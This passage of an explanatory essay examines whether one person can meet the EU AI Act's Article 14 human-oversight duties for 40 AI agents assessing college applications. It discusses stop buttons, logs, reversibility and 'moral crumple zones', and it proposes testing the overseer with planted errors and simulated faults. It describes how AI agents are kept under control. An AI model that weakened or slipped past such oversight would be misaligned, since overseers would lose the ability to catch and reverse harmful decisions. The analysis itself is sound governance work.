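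Suppose a vocational college used 40 agents to assess 1,200 applications a day, with one person who could review 90 of them. Article 14 sets no maximum number of agents per person, so assigning 40 to one person would not in itself break the law. A working stop button, clear logs and an automatic check for unusual decisions would meet several of the article's requirements.

The power to reverse a decision is harder to judge. The overseer could overturn any of the 1,200 assessments but would read only 90, so an applicant whose case raised no flag would benefit from that power only by complaining. The college could argue that the Act requires only that the overseer be able to intervene, and that reading every application would be disproportionate. A critic could answer that a person cannot effectively oversee decisions that nobody reads. Courts have not settled the question, and the answer may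 depend on how much harm a wrong decision does and how easily an applicant can have a person review it.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents at all. It depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing as it happens and to stop or reverse its actions, but agents may work too fast to follow, and some of their actions are permanent. They also see a gap between designing for oversight and carrying it out. The provider must build in or specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly require the organization using the system to implement complex ones.

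That organization does have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, which a regulator could interpret as including enough time. A college that assigned one qualified person but gave them no time to review applications might satisfy a narrow reading of these duties while creating a moral crumple zone.

One person could plausibly meet Article 14 for many agents if the agents' decisions were easy to reverse and the person had time to investigate problems. To support that claim, the college could show how many planted errors the overseer caught, how long the overseer took to notice and stop a simulated fault, and how often applicants won their appeals. If the overseer missed half of the planted errors, the college would have a much weaker case, even if the stop button worked perfectly.
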